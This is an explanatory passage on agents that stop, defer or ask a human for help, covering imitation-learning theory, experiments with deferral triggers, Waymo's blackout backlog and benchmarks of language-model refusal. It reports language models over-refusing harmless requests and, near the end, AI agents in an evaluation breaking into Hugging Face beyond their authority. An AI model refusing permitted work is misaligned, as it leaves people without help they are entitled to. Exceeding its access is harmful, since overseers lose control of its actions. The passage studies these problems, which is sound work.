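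The choice of penalty therefore matters, but designers have no reliable way to make it from offline data alone. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by running the resulting policies in the true environment, as is common for the methods they compare against. A hospital or car manufacturer may need offline learning because it cannot safely test policies this way.

Averaging also suits recoverable mistakes better than irreversible ones. Ten bad plays on a slot machine cost a few payouts, but one dose of an untested drug could kill a patient, and nothing the agent learned from it would help that patient. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the uncertainty penalty where safety is critical.

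## Agents that stop or ask for help

An offline agent that penalises disagreement still has to choose every action itself. Letting it stop, or hand control to someone more capable, gives it another option when its data don't settle which action to take. Either disagreement or unfamiliarity can trigger the stop.

An agent's mistake changes the situations it meets afterwards, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next. Suppose an agent copies an expert driver and picks a wrong action 1% of the time in situations the expert would get into. If every action after its first mistake is also wrong, the agent will be wrong on about 37 of its first 100 steps on average, while a classifier with the same 1% error rate would average one mistake in 100 inputs.

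Stopping can also do harm. Unlike a classifier that declines to label a photograph, a car that stops in the fast lane creates a new danger. Some errors are also permanent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No agent can guarantee a good result without outside information. They point out that some measures of performance hide this problem because they compare the agent with the best policy only in the states the agent has reached. An agent in Hell then gets a perfect score, because no action there can change its reward.

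### Stopping when a validator disagrees

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, extend Rejectron's search for disagreement from single inputs to whole runs. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, uses recordings of an expert's states and actions in a training environment. It also needs recordings of the same expert in the new environment, but these only have to show the states, as dashcam footage shows the road but not the steering commands. For an expert whose actions don't vary at random, it works as follows:

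1. Keep every policy that reproduces all the recorded actions, and choose any one of them as the base policy.
2. Use the state-only recordings to choose a small set of the kept policies as validators.
3. Run the base policy in the new environment, and stop at the first state where any validator would act differently.

Suppose a delivery robot has learned from recordings in which the expert always turned left at doors that were both green and wide. The base policy turns left at green doors, and a validator turns left at wide ones. In a new building with unfamiliar carpets and lighting, the robot keeps going as long as the two policies agree, but it stops at a narrow green door because they disagree there.

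Goel and colleagues require such an agent to be complete and sound. *Completeness* means that the probability of it stopping in the training environment is at most ε per run. *Soundness* means that in the new environment, its expected cost before stopping exceeds the expert's cost over the same part of the run by at most ε.

The validators should stop the agent before it departs from what the expert would do, but the learner can't identify which of the kept policies is the expert's. If many policies are kept, using all of them as validators would make the agent stop too often, even in the training environment.

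A few validators are enough. The proof models the choice of validators as a game against an opponent who draws one of the kept policies at random, with any probabilities. The opponent wins on a recorded run if its policy departs from the base policy before any validator does. If the learner draws *K* validators with the same probabilities, the opponent's policy is one of *K* + 1 interchangeable draws, so its chance of being the first to depart is at most 1/(*K* + 1). With 1/ρ validators, rounded up, that chance is below ρ, so 20 validators are enough for a tolerated failure rate of 5%.

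The learner doesn't know the opponent's probabilities, but the minimax theorem for two-player games deals with this. Since a good reply exists to every set of probabilities, there is also a single random way of choosing validators that does equally well against all of them, including an opponent who always picks the expert's policy. The number of validators doesn't depend on the length of the runs or the number of policies. (The 5% is an average over random choices of validators, so the algorithm draws several sets and uses them all. For 95% confidence it draws seven, which makes 140 validators.)

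The recordings have to come from the expert because the base policy and the expert reach the same states, apart from chance, until their actions first differ. With a million policies, these 140 validators and 100,000 recorded runs from each environment, the theorem limits unnecessary stops to 3.9% of runs and the excess cost to about 22% of the highest possible cost of a run.

An alternative is to run Rejectron separately at each of the *H* steps in a run. The errors could then add up, so each step needs a tolerance about *H* times smaller. This multiplies the number of recordings needed by about *H*², or 10,000 for a 100-step run. SeqRejectron avoids this factor, but its requirements can still grow with the length of the run. The maximum cost of a run rises from 1 to *H* if each step can cost 1, and using a separate policy for each step makes the policy set larger.

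The guarantee again depends on realizability, meaning that the expert's policy must be in the learner's set of policies. Goel and colleagues give the example of a car that trained on dry roads and pulls over in a blizzard. SeqRejectron would pull over only if the set includes policies that fit the recordings but drive differently on ice.

Goel and colleagues also cover experts outside the set and report that the guarantees weaken gradually. But they measure the mismatch by the probability that the best policy in the set departs from the expert at least once in a run. A policy that differs on a random 0.1% of steps will do so in 63% of 1,000-step runs, so this extension may not help much with long tasks.

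If the expert's actions vary at random, two good policies may give slightly different probabilities at every step. SeqRejectron adds up these differences, measured by squared Hellinger distance, and stops the agent when the total for any validator passes a threshold. A policy that turns left 50% of the time and one that does so 60% of the time differ by about 0.005 per step, so a threshold of 0.1 stops the agent after 20 such steps. Probabilities of 10% and 90% differ by 0.4, so the agent stops immediately. Goel and colleagues don't know of an efficient way to run this version on large policy sets.

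Soundness ignores what happens after the agent stops, so an agent that stops on a level crossing could still satisfy it. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse a version in which the expert takes over and the cost of the whole run counts. The guarantee for this version limits the risk that the agent hands over when the expert can no longer recover.

### Asking when plausible policies disagree

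In Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, the agent learns while it acts, in a world that never resets. It starts with a list of policies that the demonstrator might be following and a prior probability for each. Every time the demonstrator acts, the agent updates these probabilities. At each step it does the following:

1. Rank the policies by probability. Keep a policy if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that policy and all those ranked above it.
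2. Give each action the lowest probability that any kept policy assigns to it.
3. Act according to these probabilities, and use the probability left over to ask the demonstrator to choose instead.

Suppose α is 0.1 and three policies have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The agent keeps the second, since 0.25 is more than a tenth of 0.95, but drops the third, since 0.05 is less than a tenth of 1. If the first policy turns left with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.6, the agent turns left with probability 0.6, turns right with probability 0.2, and asks with the remaining 0.2. If both policies turned left and right with probability 0.5 each, the agent's probabilities of turning left and right would sum to 1 and it wouldn't ask. So the agent asks because the policies disagree, not because the demonstrator's own behaviour varies.

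This is a softer version of the KWIK loop, which deletes a hypothesis after one contradiction. If *w* is the prior probability of the demonstrator's true policy, the probability that the agent keeps that policy at every step is at least 1 − α/*w*. While it keeps that policy, the agent is no more likely than the demonstrator to choose any given action on its own, so it won't choose one that the demonstrator would never take. A smaller α makes the agent safer, but the agent then keeps more policies and asks for help more often.

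Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator's probability of asking for help falls towards zero. They also prove that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in control, it stays unlikely with the imitator in control, provided the true policy is always among those the imitator keeps. So nobody has to list the dangerous events in advance, as long as the demonstrator would almost never cause them.

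However, the bound is extremely loose. It grows with the square of the number of steps and with 1/α³, and shrinks only with the cube of the logarithm of the event's original probability.

A toy example shows how loose the theorem is. An imitator helps a travel agent recommend restaurants to three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. There are 531,441 possible policies, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average across 20 runs, and no client quit. Only about three steps in eight called for a recommendation, so it asked for help on roughly 4% of those. If all the policies start out equally likely, the theorem is useful here only for events to which the demonstrator gives a probability below e^(−6 × 10¹⁹), which for practical purposes are events the demonstrator would never cause.

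The method's behavior in the example is encouraging, but the true policy was on the list. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic and that they have no general advice on estimating *w*, which the designer needs to choose α.

### Asking when an input is far from answered ones

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses distance instead. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, and each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period is the product of these probabilities, and its *regret* is the mentor's chance minus its own. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

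The main assumption is *local generalization*, which says that an action the mentor chose for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. If the mentor would choose action *a* for input *x* and chose *a*′ for input *x*′, then

|safety of *a* at *x* − safety of *a*′ at *x*| ≤ *L* × distance between *x* and *x*′

A distance rule suits this assumption because the distance limits the harm from copying an earlier answer. If *L* is 0.02 and the agent copies answers only from inputs within 0.3, a wrong action adds at most 0.6 percentage points to the risk at that step. Local generalization lets the correct action change between nearby inputs, as long as a wrong action does little harm, whereas the Lipschitz scores fixed the label within a certain distance of a training example.

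The algorithm first uses a standard method called Hedge, which gives more weight to policies that matched the mentor's earlier answers and draws one of them to propose an action. It also occasionally asks the mentor at random, to keep learning. The agent then finds the nearest input for which the mentor chose the proposed action, and asks for help if that input is too far away. Suppose the agent proposes a high dose for a patient, and the threshold is 0.3. The most similar earlier patient is 0.1 away but received a low dose, and the nearest who received a high dose is 0.5 away. The agent asks for help, although an ordinary novelty detector would have classified this patient as familiar.

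Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits how much harm each one does. Together they make the agent's regret and its rate of asking approach zero as the number of steps grows. This requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known set that is simple enough to learn. In one version of the theorem, the inputs also must not be too concentrated in one small region.

Local generalization is not enough without a limit on the policy set. Plaut and colleagues prove this by dividing the inputs into many narrow sections, each with its own safe action, so the mentor's answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. With *L* = 1, 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. Each wrong guess adds 0.0025 percentage points of risk on average, and the agent makes about 450,000 of them. Its chance of survival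 is roughly 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would certainly have survived.

Even with a suitable policy set, the guarantee is weak when inputs have many features. For *T* steps and *n* features, regret shrinks in proportion to *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)), and the number of questions grows in proportion to *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)). If we ignore constants and logarithms, a million steps give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions with one feature, and a regret of 0.52 and about 720,000 questions with ten.

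Plaut and colleagues chose distance partly because Bayesian methods need a suitable prior and are often impractical to compute. Their own algorithm is also hard to compute, because Hedge has to keep a weight for every policy in a finite approximation of the policy set. With a complexity of 10 and an accuracy of 0.01, their bound on the size of that approximation is about 10³⁶ policies. The distance check is much easier to compute, and they suggest that an out-of-distribution detector could supply the distance. But if the detector gives a patient with a dangerous allergy almost the same features as one without it, local generalization fails unless *L* is very large, and the bound on regret grows in proportion to *L*.

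The 2025 paper extends the result to environments where actions affect later states and some actions can't be undone. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and follows a separate path, so an agent stuck in a permanently bad state no longer gets a perfect score. They prove that the average regret per step and the rate of asking both approach zero, even with infinitely many states, but convergence can again be slow. With ten features, halving the bound on average regret takes about four million times as many steps.

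### Comparing triggers in experiments

These theorems don't show which trigger works best with trained networks. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compares several triggers in 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five simulated robot tasks. In each, a novice agent had mastered an easier or different version of the task and could hand control to a simulated expert at any step. Each step under the expert's control carried a penalty, and the score averaged results over a range of penalty sizes. The score therefore combines success with the penalty for asking.

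The researchers tested five confidence scores, a novelty detector called Deep SVDD, and a trigger that fires at random with a fixed probability. Deep SVDD learns to map familiar inputs close to a central point and flags inputs that land far from it. The expert wasn't available during training, so the researchers chose thresholds by simulating a deliberately under-trained novice that could get help from the real novice, which stood in for the expert.

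No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. Confidence scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD, a novelty detector, in 10 environments. This is evidence against assuming that a novelty detector makes a good trigger for asking for help, but it isn't conclusive, because Danesh and colleagues ran Deep SVDD with its default settings. They also didn't test disagreement among separately trained agents.

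Part of the problem seems to be that a threshold on a single score is too simple. When the researchers trained a network to decide when to ask, with access to the expert and the test environment, results improved substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. A designer wouldn't have that access beforehand, but an agent that keeps learning in use might. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) similarly reports that, in simulated exploration, its learned method for requesting help covered more ground and made more progress per alert than a fixed threshold and two other triggers.

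*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine scores for detecting failing runs by robots that had learned from human demonstrations. The robots did four simulated tasks, such as putting a square on a peg, and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. The designer uses only successful runs to set a threshold for each moment of the task, which limits false alarms on further successful runs under the same conditions.

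The table gives simulation results for four of the scores. The 16 comparisons cover four tasks, each with and without a camera that moves during the run, and two measures of accuracy.

| Score | What it measures | Best of nine | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | how improbable the robot's observations are | 9 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| RND | how badly a network predicts a fixed random function that it learned on successful runs | 2 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
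| STAC | how much the robot's successive plans conflict | 4 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| PCA-kmeans | distance to the nearest cluster of training observations | 0 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

Some novelty scores did well here, but one based on plain distance did badly. STAC took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for logpZO, and usually raised the alarm after a successful run would have finished. Xu and colleagues left out ensembles because they take a lot of compute to run and RND had beaten them in earlier work.

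The best score in each case had an average *balanced accuracy* of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that the detector catches and the share of successes that it lets pass, so flagging every run would give 50%. These results are somewhat better than a designer should expect, because they wouldn't know in advance which score would be best.

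False alarms became a serious problem when the real tasks changed. The researchers crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or gave the robot a green cleaning towel when it had trained only with white and grey ones. The robots still succeeded sometimes, but with thresholds from the familiar conditions, most scores got worse, and in some cases the detector flagged nearly every successful run. Thresholds from successful runs under the new conditions worked better, but a designer can set those only after the robot has succeeded there. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these alarms were reasonable because the successful runs were often slow or jerky.

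Disagreement triggers raise false alarms too. In *WISER-RL* (2026), a GPT model takes control of a robot when two samples of the robot's planned actions differ too much. Early in training, this trigger flagged failing runs from about step 50. Later it also flagged runs in which the robot was unsure but succeeded. Typical disagreement fell from about 0.8 to 0.6 over nine rounds of training, so the robot needed fewer takeovers. Both samples come from one policy, so they can also differ because the policy has learned two good ways to do the task.

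*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested how well disagreement among five separately trained models tracked their errors in predicting what a robot would observe next. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when a policy trained for the task chose the actions, but only 0.03 when random actions took the robot away from the training data. A score that weighted disagreement and closeness to the training data equally ranked the errors better than disagreement alone.

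## What refusing every unfamiliar situation costs

A system that refuses everything unfamiliar can't do anything new. In Taylor and colleagues' screwdriver example, a system sees detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. If its concept of a screwdriver is too simple, it may make the tiny, useless screwdrivers described earlier. But if the concept covers only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers, the system can't make any, because it can't copy one to the precision of the scan. If it lacks the exact shades of paint, for example, a critic trained to tell new screwdrivers from the originals could reject everything it makes for that reason alone.

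Looser rules have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the system takes 100 measurements of each new screwdriver and accepts it only if every measurement falls within the range that covers 99% of the originals. If the measurements vary independently, an ordinary screwdriver passes all 100 checks only 37% of the time. Taylor and colleagues suggest requiring similarity only in the important features, but they note that the method for finding those features may accept some very strange objects.

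### When blanket refusal breaks even

An invented example shows how to weigh this cost against the errors that refusal prevents. An agent receives 1,000 tasks, and 400 of them are unlike its training data. Its consistent hypotheses agree on the right action for 300 of the 400, agree on a wrong action for 20, and disagree about the other 80. A completed task earns 1 point, a deferral costs 0.5, and an error costs *L*. On the 400 unfamiliar tasks, the two rules score as follows:

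blanket refusal: 400 × (−0.5) = −200

ambiguity-based deferral: 300 − (80 × 0.5) − 20*L* = 260 − 20*L*

| Cost of an error (*L*) | Blanket refusal | Ambiguity-based deferral |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −200 | 240 |
| 10 | −200 | 60 |
| 23 | −200 | −200 |
| 100 | −200 | −1,740 |

The rules break even when an error costs 23 times as much as a completed task earns. The 80 disagreements don't affect this figure, because both rules defer on them. What matters is how many right answers the hypotheses share for each mistake they share. If they share *r* right answers and *w* mistakes, and a deferral costs *d*, the break-even point is

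*L* = *d* + (*r*/*w*)(1 + *d*)

If the hypotheses disagreed about 15 of the 20 tasks that they get wrong together, only 5 shared mistakes would remain, and the break-even point would rise to 90.5. With 260 shared right answers and 60 shared mistakes, it would fall to 7. If each deferral lost the agent 5 points, as it might for a car that stops in traffic, the original agent's break-even point would be 95.

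So far the comparison has left out the 600 familiar tasks, which makes blanket refusal look slightly better than it is. Suppose the hypotheses disagree about 30 of them, and an agent that answers all 30 gets half wrong. A rule based only on unfamiliarity answers them and scores 15 − 15*L*, while ambiguity-based deferral scores −15. Over all 1,000 tasks, the break-even value of *L* is then 86. If the agent refused unfamiliar tasks and also checked familiar ones for disagreement, the break-even value would return to 23.

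The calculation also assumes that adding a refusal rule doesn't change how well the agent does the tasks it accepts. That isn't always true, since outlier exposure cut accuracy by more than 10% on known classes whose appearance had changed.

### Why the loss grows with capability

An agent that refuses every unfamiliar task scores −200 on those tasks, however capable it is. A more capable agent could complete more of them, so it gives up more by refusing. The next table compares the original agent with a weaker and a stronger one.

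| Agent | Agree rightly | Agree wrongly | Disagree | Score if *L* = 10 | Break-even *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 40 | 20 | 340 | −330 | 3.5 |
| Original | 300 | 20 | 80 | 60 | 23 |
| Stronger | 380 | 5 | 15 | 322.5 | 114.5 |

When an error deducts 10 points, the weaker agent scores higher if it refuses every unfamiliar task. The same policy lowers the original agent's score by 260 points and the stronger agent's by 522.5.

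This pattern holds only if greater capability reduces shared mistakes, or at least doesn't add many. If a stronger agent's hypotheses agreed correctly on 360 tasks, agreed incorrectly on 30 and disagreed on 10, its break-even point would be 18.5, lower than the original agent's. More accurate language models tend to share more of their errors, so a designer can't assume that a more capable agent is safer to trust when its hypotheses agree.

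Scores on ARC-AGI-3 give a rough idea of how quickly the loss from refusing can grow. The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark puts agents in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. An agent that refused every unfamiliar environment would score zero. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the best score by a leading model was 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, so refusing would have lost almost nothing. In September 2026, the foundation reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its standard setup for like-for-like comparisons. A wrong move in these environments does no harm outside the game, though, so a high score is little evidence that an agent should act in unfamiliar situations where mistakes are serious.

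### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a person to confirm that its choice is the safest. The company had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages. In this one, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

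Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals failed as early as noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and the remote staff took longer to reply. A car waits for an answer after sending a request, so some cars stood still at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

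The filing doesn't give an average wait. It reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., when 829 cars drove there at some point. Some of these stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars. (KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 robotaxis, but the figure counts stops. The Voice of San Francisco notes that some cars stopped more than once.)

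The stops affected people who had nothing to do with Waymo. At 5:46 p.m., the mayor texted the company's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire (Mass Transit, 2026). KQED reported that a 911 dispatcher also spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services, although that doesn't measure how long any car waited.

Neither of Waymo's accounts describes the test that makes a car ask for confirmation, so this case can't show whether unfamiliarity or disagreement is a better trigger. It does show that the harm from a deferral can depend on how many others happen at the same time. The invented example gave each deferral a penalty of 0.5, which is reasonable if requests arrive independently, but a power cut makes many cars ask for confirmation at once.

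Suppose ten remote operators can each answer one request a minute from self-driving cars. If nine requests arrive each minute, the operators can usually keep up. If 15 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, so after 20 minutes 100 cars are waiting and the next one will wait 10 minutes. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. Blocked cars can also block each other. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, which studies law and technology, freeing one car may require moving another first, which is difficult if the remote operators treat each car separately.

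Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's trouble during the San Francisco outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This seems mostly right, since Waymo kept the service running for almost an hour after requests surged. But slow replies left cars standing in intersections only because Waymo had designed them to wait for an answer. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

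Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can now also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests, so people can settle a question once for a whole area instead of hundreds of times at separate intersections. A car that refused every unfamiliar situation would benefit less, because a blackout, flood or earthquake can make a whole city look unfamiliar, whether or not the correct action is clear.

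### What language models' refusals respond to

Language models also decline requests, but often for reasons that have little to do with unfamiliarity. A request can be harmful, unanswerable or unfamiliar without being either of the other two.

| Request | Likely to resemble training text? | Can the model settle the answer? | Should it answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to kill a frozen computer program | yes | yes | yes |
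| A dog's dose at 5 mg per kilogram, without its weight | yes | no | not until it knows the weight |
| 48,271 × 9,316 | the exact sum, probably not | yes: 449,692,636 | yes |
| How to make a nerve agent | partly | perhaps | no |

Safety training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests can also make them refuse harmless ones that look similar. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that tests with *XSTest*, a set of 250 handwritten safe prompts, identified certain words as a primary cause of these false refusals. A model that refuses to explain how to "kill" a program is doing almost the opposite of novelty detection, because it refuses requests that resemble harmful examples from its training.

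*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) combined ten public test sets into 7,664 prompts, 5,914 of them from tests of false refusal, and gave each prompt once to six models. The models scored close to the maximum on the classic tests of false refusal, so those tests leave little room to measure further improvement.

False refusals remain a problem in some specialised work. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* tested small models that an organisation can run on its own computers, and found that telling a model about a legal role or authority could make it refuse more often, even though such a role should make a question about crime easier to justify. The paper cites a similar result in cybersecurity, where models refused more often when the prompt stated that the user had authorisation. This may be because words about crime and authorisation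 make a prompt look more like the harmful ones from safety training.

A low refusal rate isn't enough to show that a model refuses the right things, because a model that answers everything never makes a false refusal. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 models on 141 prompts about biological research and keeps a separate set of 15 prompts that a model should refuse, which ask for usable procedures with an explicitly harmful aim. Each model receives these 15 prompts five times. The paper's standard for a well-aligned model is to refuse at least 95% of the time, so it can answer at most three of the 75 attempts.

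Unanswerable questions need a different test. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) sets aside refusals on grounds of safety or policy and gives 20 language models more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. The unanswerable questions fall into six groups: those with no known answer, those based on a false premise, those whose answers may have changed since training, those that ask for an opinion, those missing a key fact, and those where the user's intention is unclear. The paper's example of a missing fact is the dog's weight in the question about its dose. A 10-kilogram dog needs 50 mg and a 30-kilogram dog needs 150 mg, so the possible weights lead to different answers, much as hypotheses that all fit the data can. The learner should therefore ask for this dog's weight, which more training data wouldn't reveal.

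For some of their tests, Kirichenko and colleagues took ordinary maths and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. The remaining text still looks like a standard exam question, so a novelty detector would be unlikely to flag it, although no one could answer it.

The models' ability to abstain varied widely. They almost always did so on one set of questions with no known answer, but almost never on a set of medical questions called MediQ. Larger versions of the same model were hardly any better at it. When they did abstain, they were usually right to, so their main fault was answering too often. (A separate model judged the responses and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, so small differences between models may not mean much.)

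Training two models to reason step by step made them abstain 24% less on average than their ordinary counterparts. The reasoning models often invented missing facts, or expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have some internal indication that a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain. A carefully written instruction made models abstain more often in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how often current ones make the same mistakes.

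Neither kind of test measures whether a model refuses unfamiliar requests. The closest group in *AbstentionBench* contains questions whose answers may have changed since training, and checking for unfamiliarity would do little to catch them. The question "Who is the president?" looks just as familiar after a country elects a new president. Comparing answers across models may not reveal the error either, because models trained on the same old data may all give the same outdated name. Refusing unfamiliar requests would also block much useful work, because nearly every long document or piece of code that someone gives a model is new as a whole.

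### When refusing everything unfamiliar is the better rule

Blanket refusal makes most sense when an error would cause irreversible harm. Under the same assumptions as before, acting on an unfamiliar task is worthwhile only if the probability of a shared mistake is below 1.5/(*L* + 1). When *L* is 23, this limit is 6.25%, which matches the original agent's 20 mistakes in 320 shared answers. When *L* is 1,000, the limit is about 0.15%. To be 95% confident that the agent was below that limit, a designer would need to see it complete about 2,000 test tasks without an error. Those tests would also have to be representative of the unfamiliar tasks the agent will face later, which may not be known.

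A second reason is that the designer may not trust the hypothesis set. The example assumed 20 shared mistakes, but in practice the number could be 2 or 200. The danger is greater for an agent that searches for the best plan, because it may pick out the mistakes. Taylor and colleagues quote Stuart Russell's warning that a system optimising an objective that ignores some variables will often push those variables to extreme values. Suppose the original agent compares 50 plans drawn at random from those its hypotheses agree on, 6.25% of which are mistakes, and mistaken plans always look best. It then has about a 96% chance of choosing a mistaken plan.

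Staying close to familiar examples removes many dangerous plans, but it may not remove all of them. Arbital warns that even a narrow, simple concept could include dangerous instances, and that a powerful enough search might find them.

Blanket refusal is also a good choice when people can review unfamiliar tasks with little effort. In the example, deferred tasks stayed undone. Suppose instead that a person completes each one correctly, and that we deduct 0.1 points for the person's effort, so a deferral earns 0.9 points. Blanket refusal then scores 360 and ambiguity-based deferral scores 372 − 20*L*, so blanket refusal is better whenever *L*, the penalty for an error, is more than 0.6. But it also sends reviewers 400 tasks instead of 80, and the Waymo case shows what can happen when requests exceed the staff available. Ambiguity-based deferral can need much less help if the true policy is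 on the agent's list, as it was for the restaurant imitator, which asked about roughly 4% of its recommendations.

Arbital suggests reducing reviewers' work by flagging only the unusual steps of a plan. A machine that makes a burrito could buy the ingredients and cook them the usual way without asking. If it had a reason to build the burrito with a nanomachine instead, it would show the user that step before taking it. Such a system can take on a new task as long as someone checks the unfamiliar parts, but it still depends on users noticing what is wrong with a step.

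Sometimes a regulator imposes blanket refusal. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The order also keeps its cars off freeways with no construction, where they may drive well. That is a loss, but a broad ban is easier to enforce than a rule that requires each car to recognise every construction zone in time.

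The 2026 incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authority raise the separate problem of permission. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described in an August report how OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. An agent may have seen many similar break-ins in training, and all its hypotheses may agree on how to carry out the next one, but neither gives it permission to do so. Limits on what an agent can access address this problem more directly than deferral or abstention. Ambiguity-based deferral could help if the hypotheses were about what the operators allow, because the agent would then stop when it was unclear whether a system was off limits.
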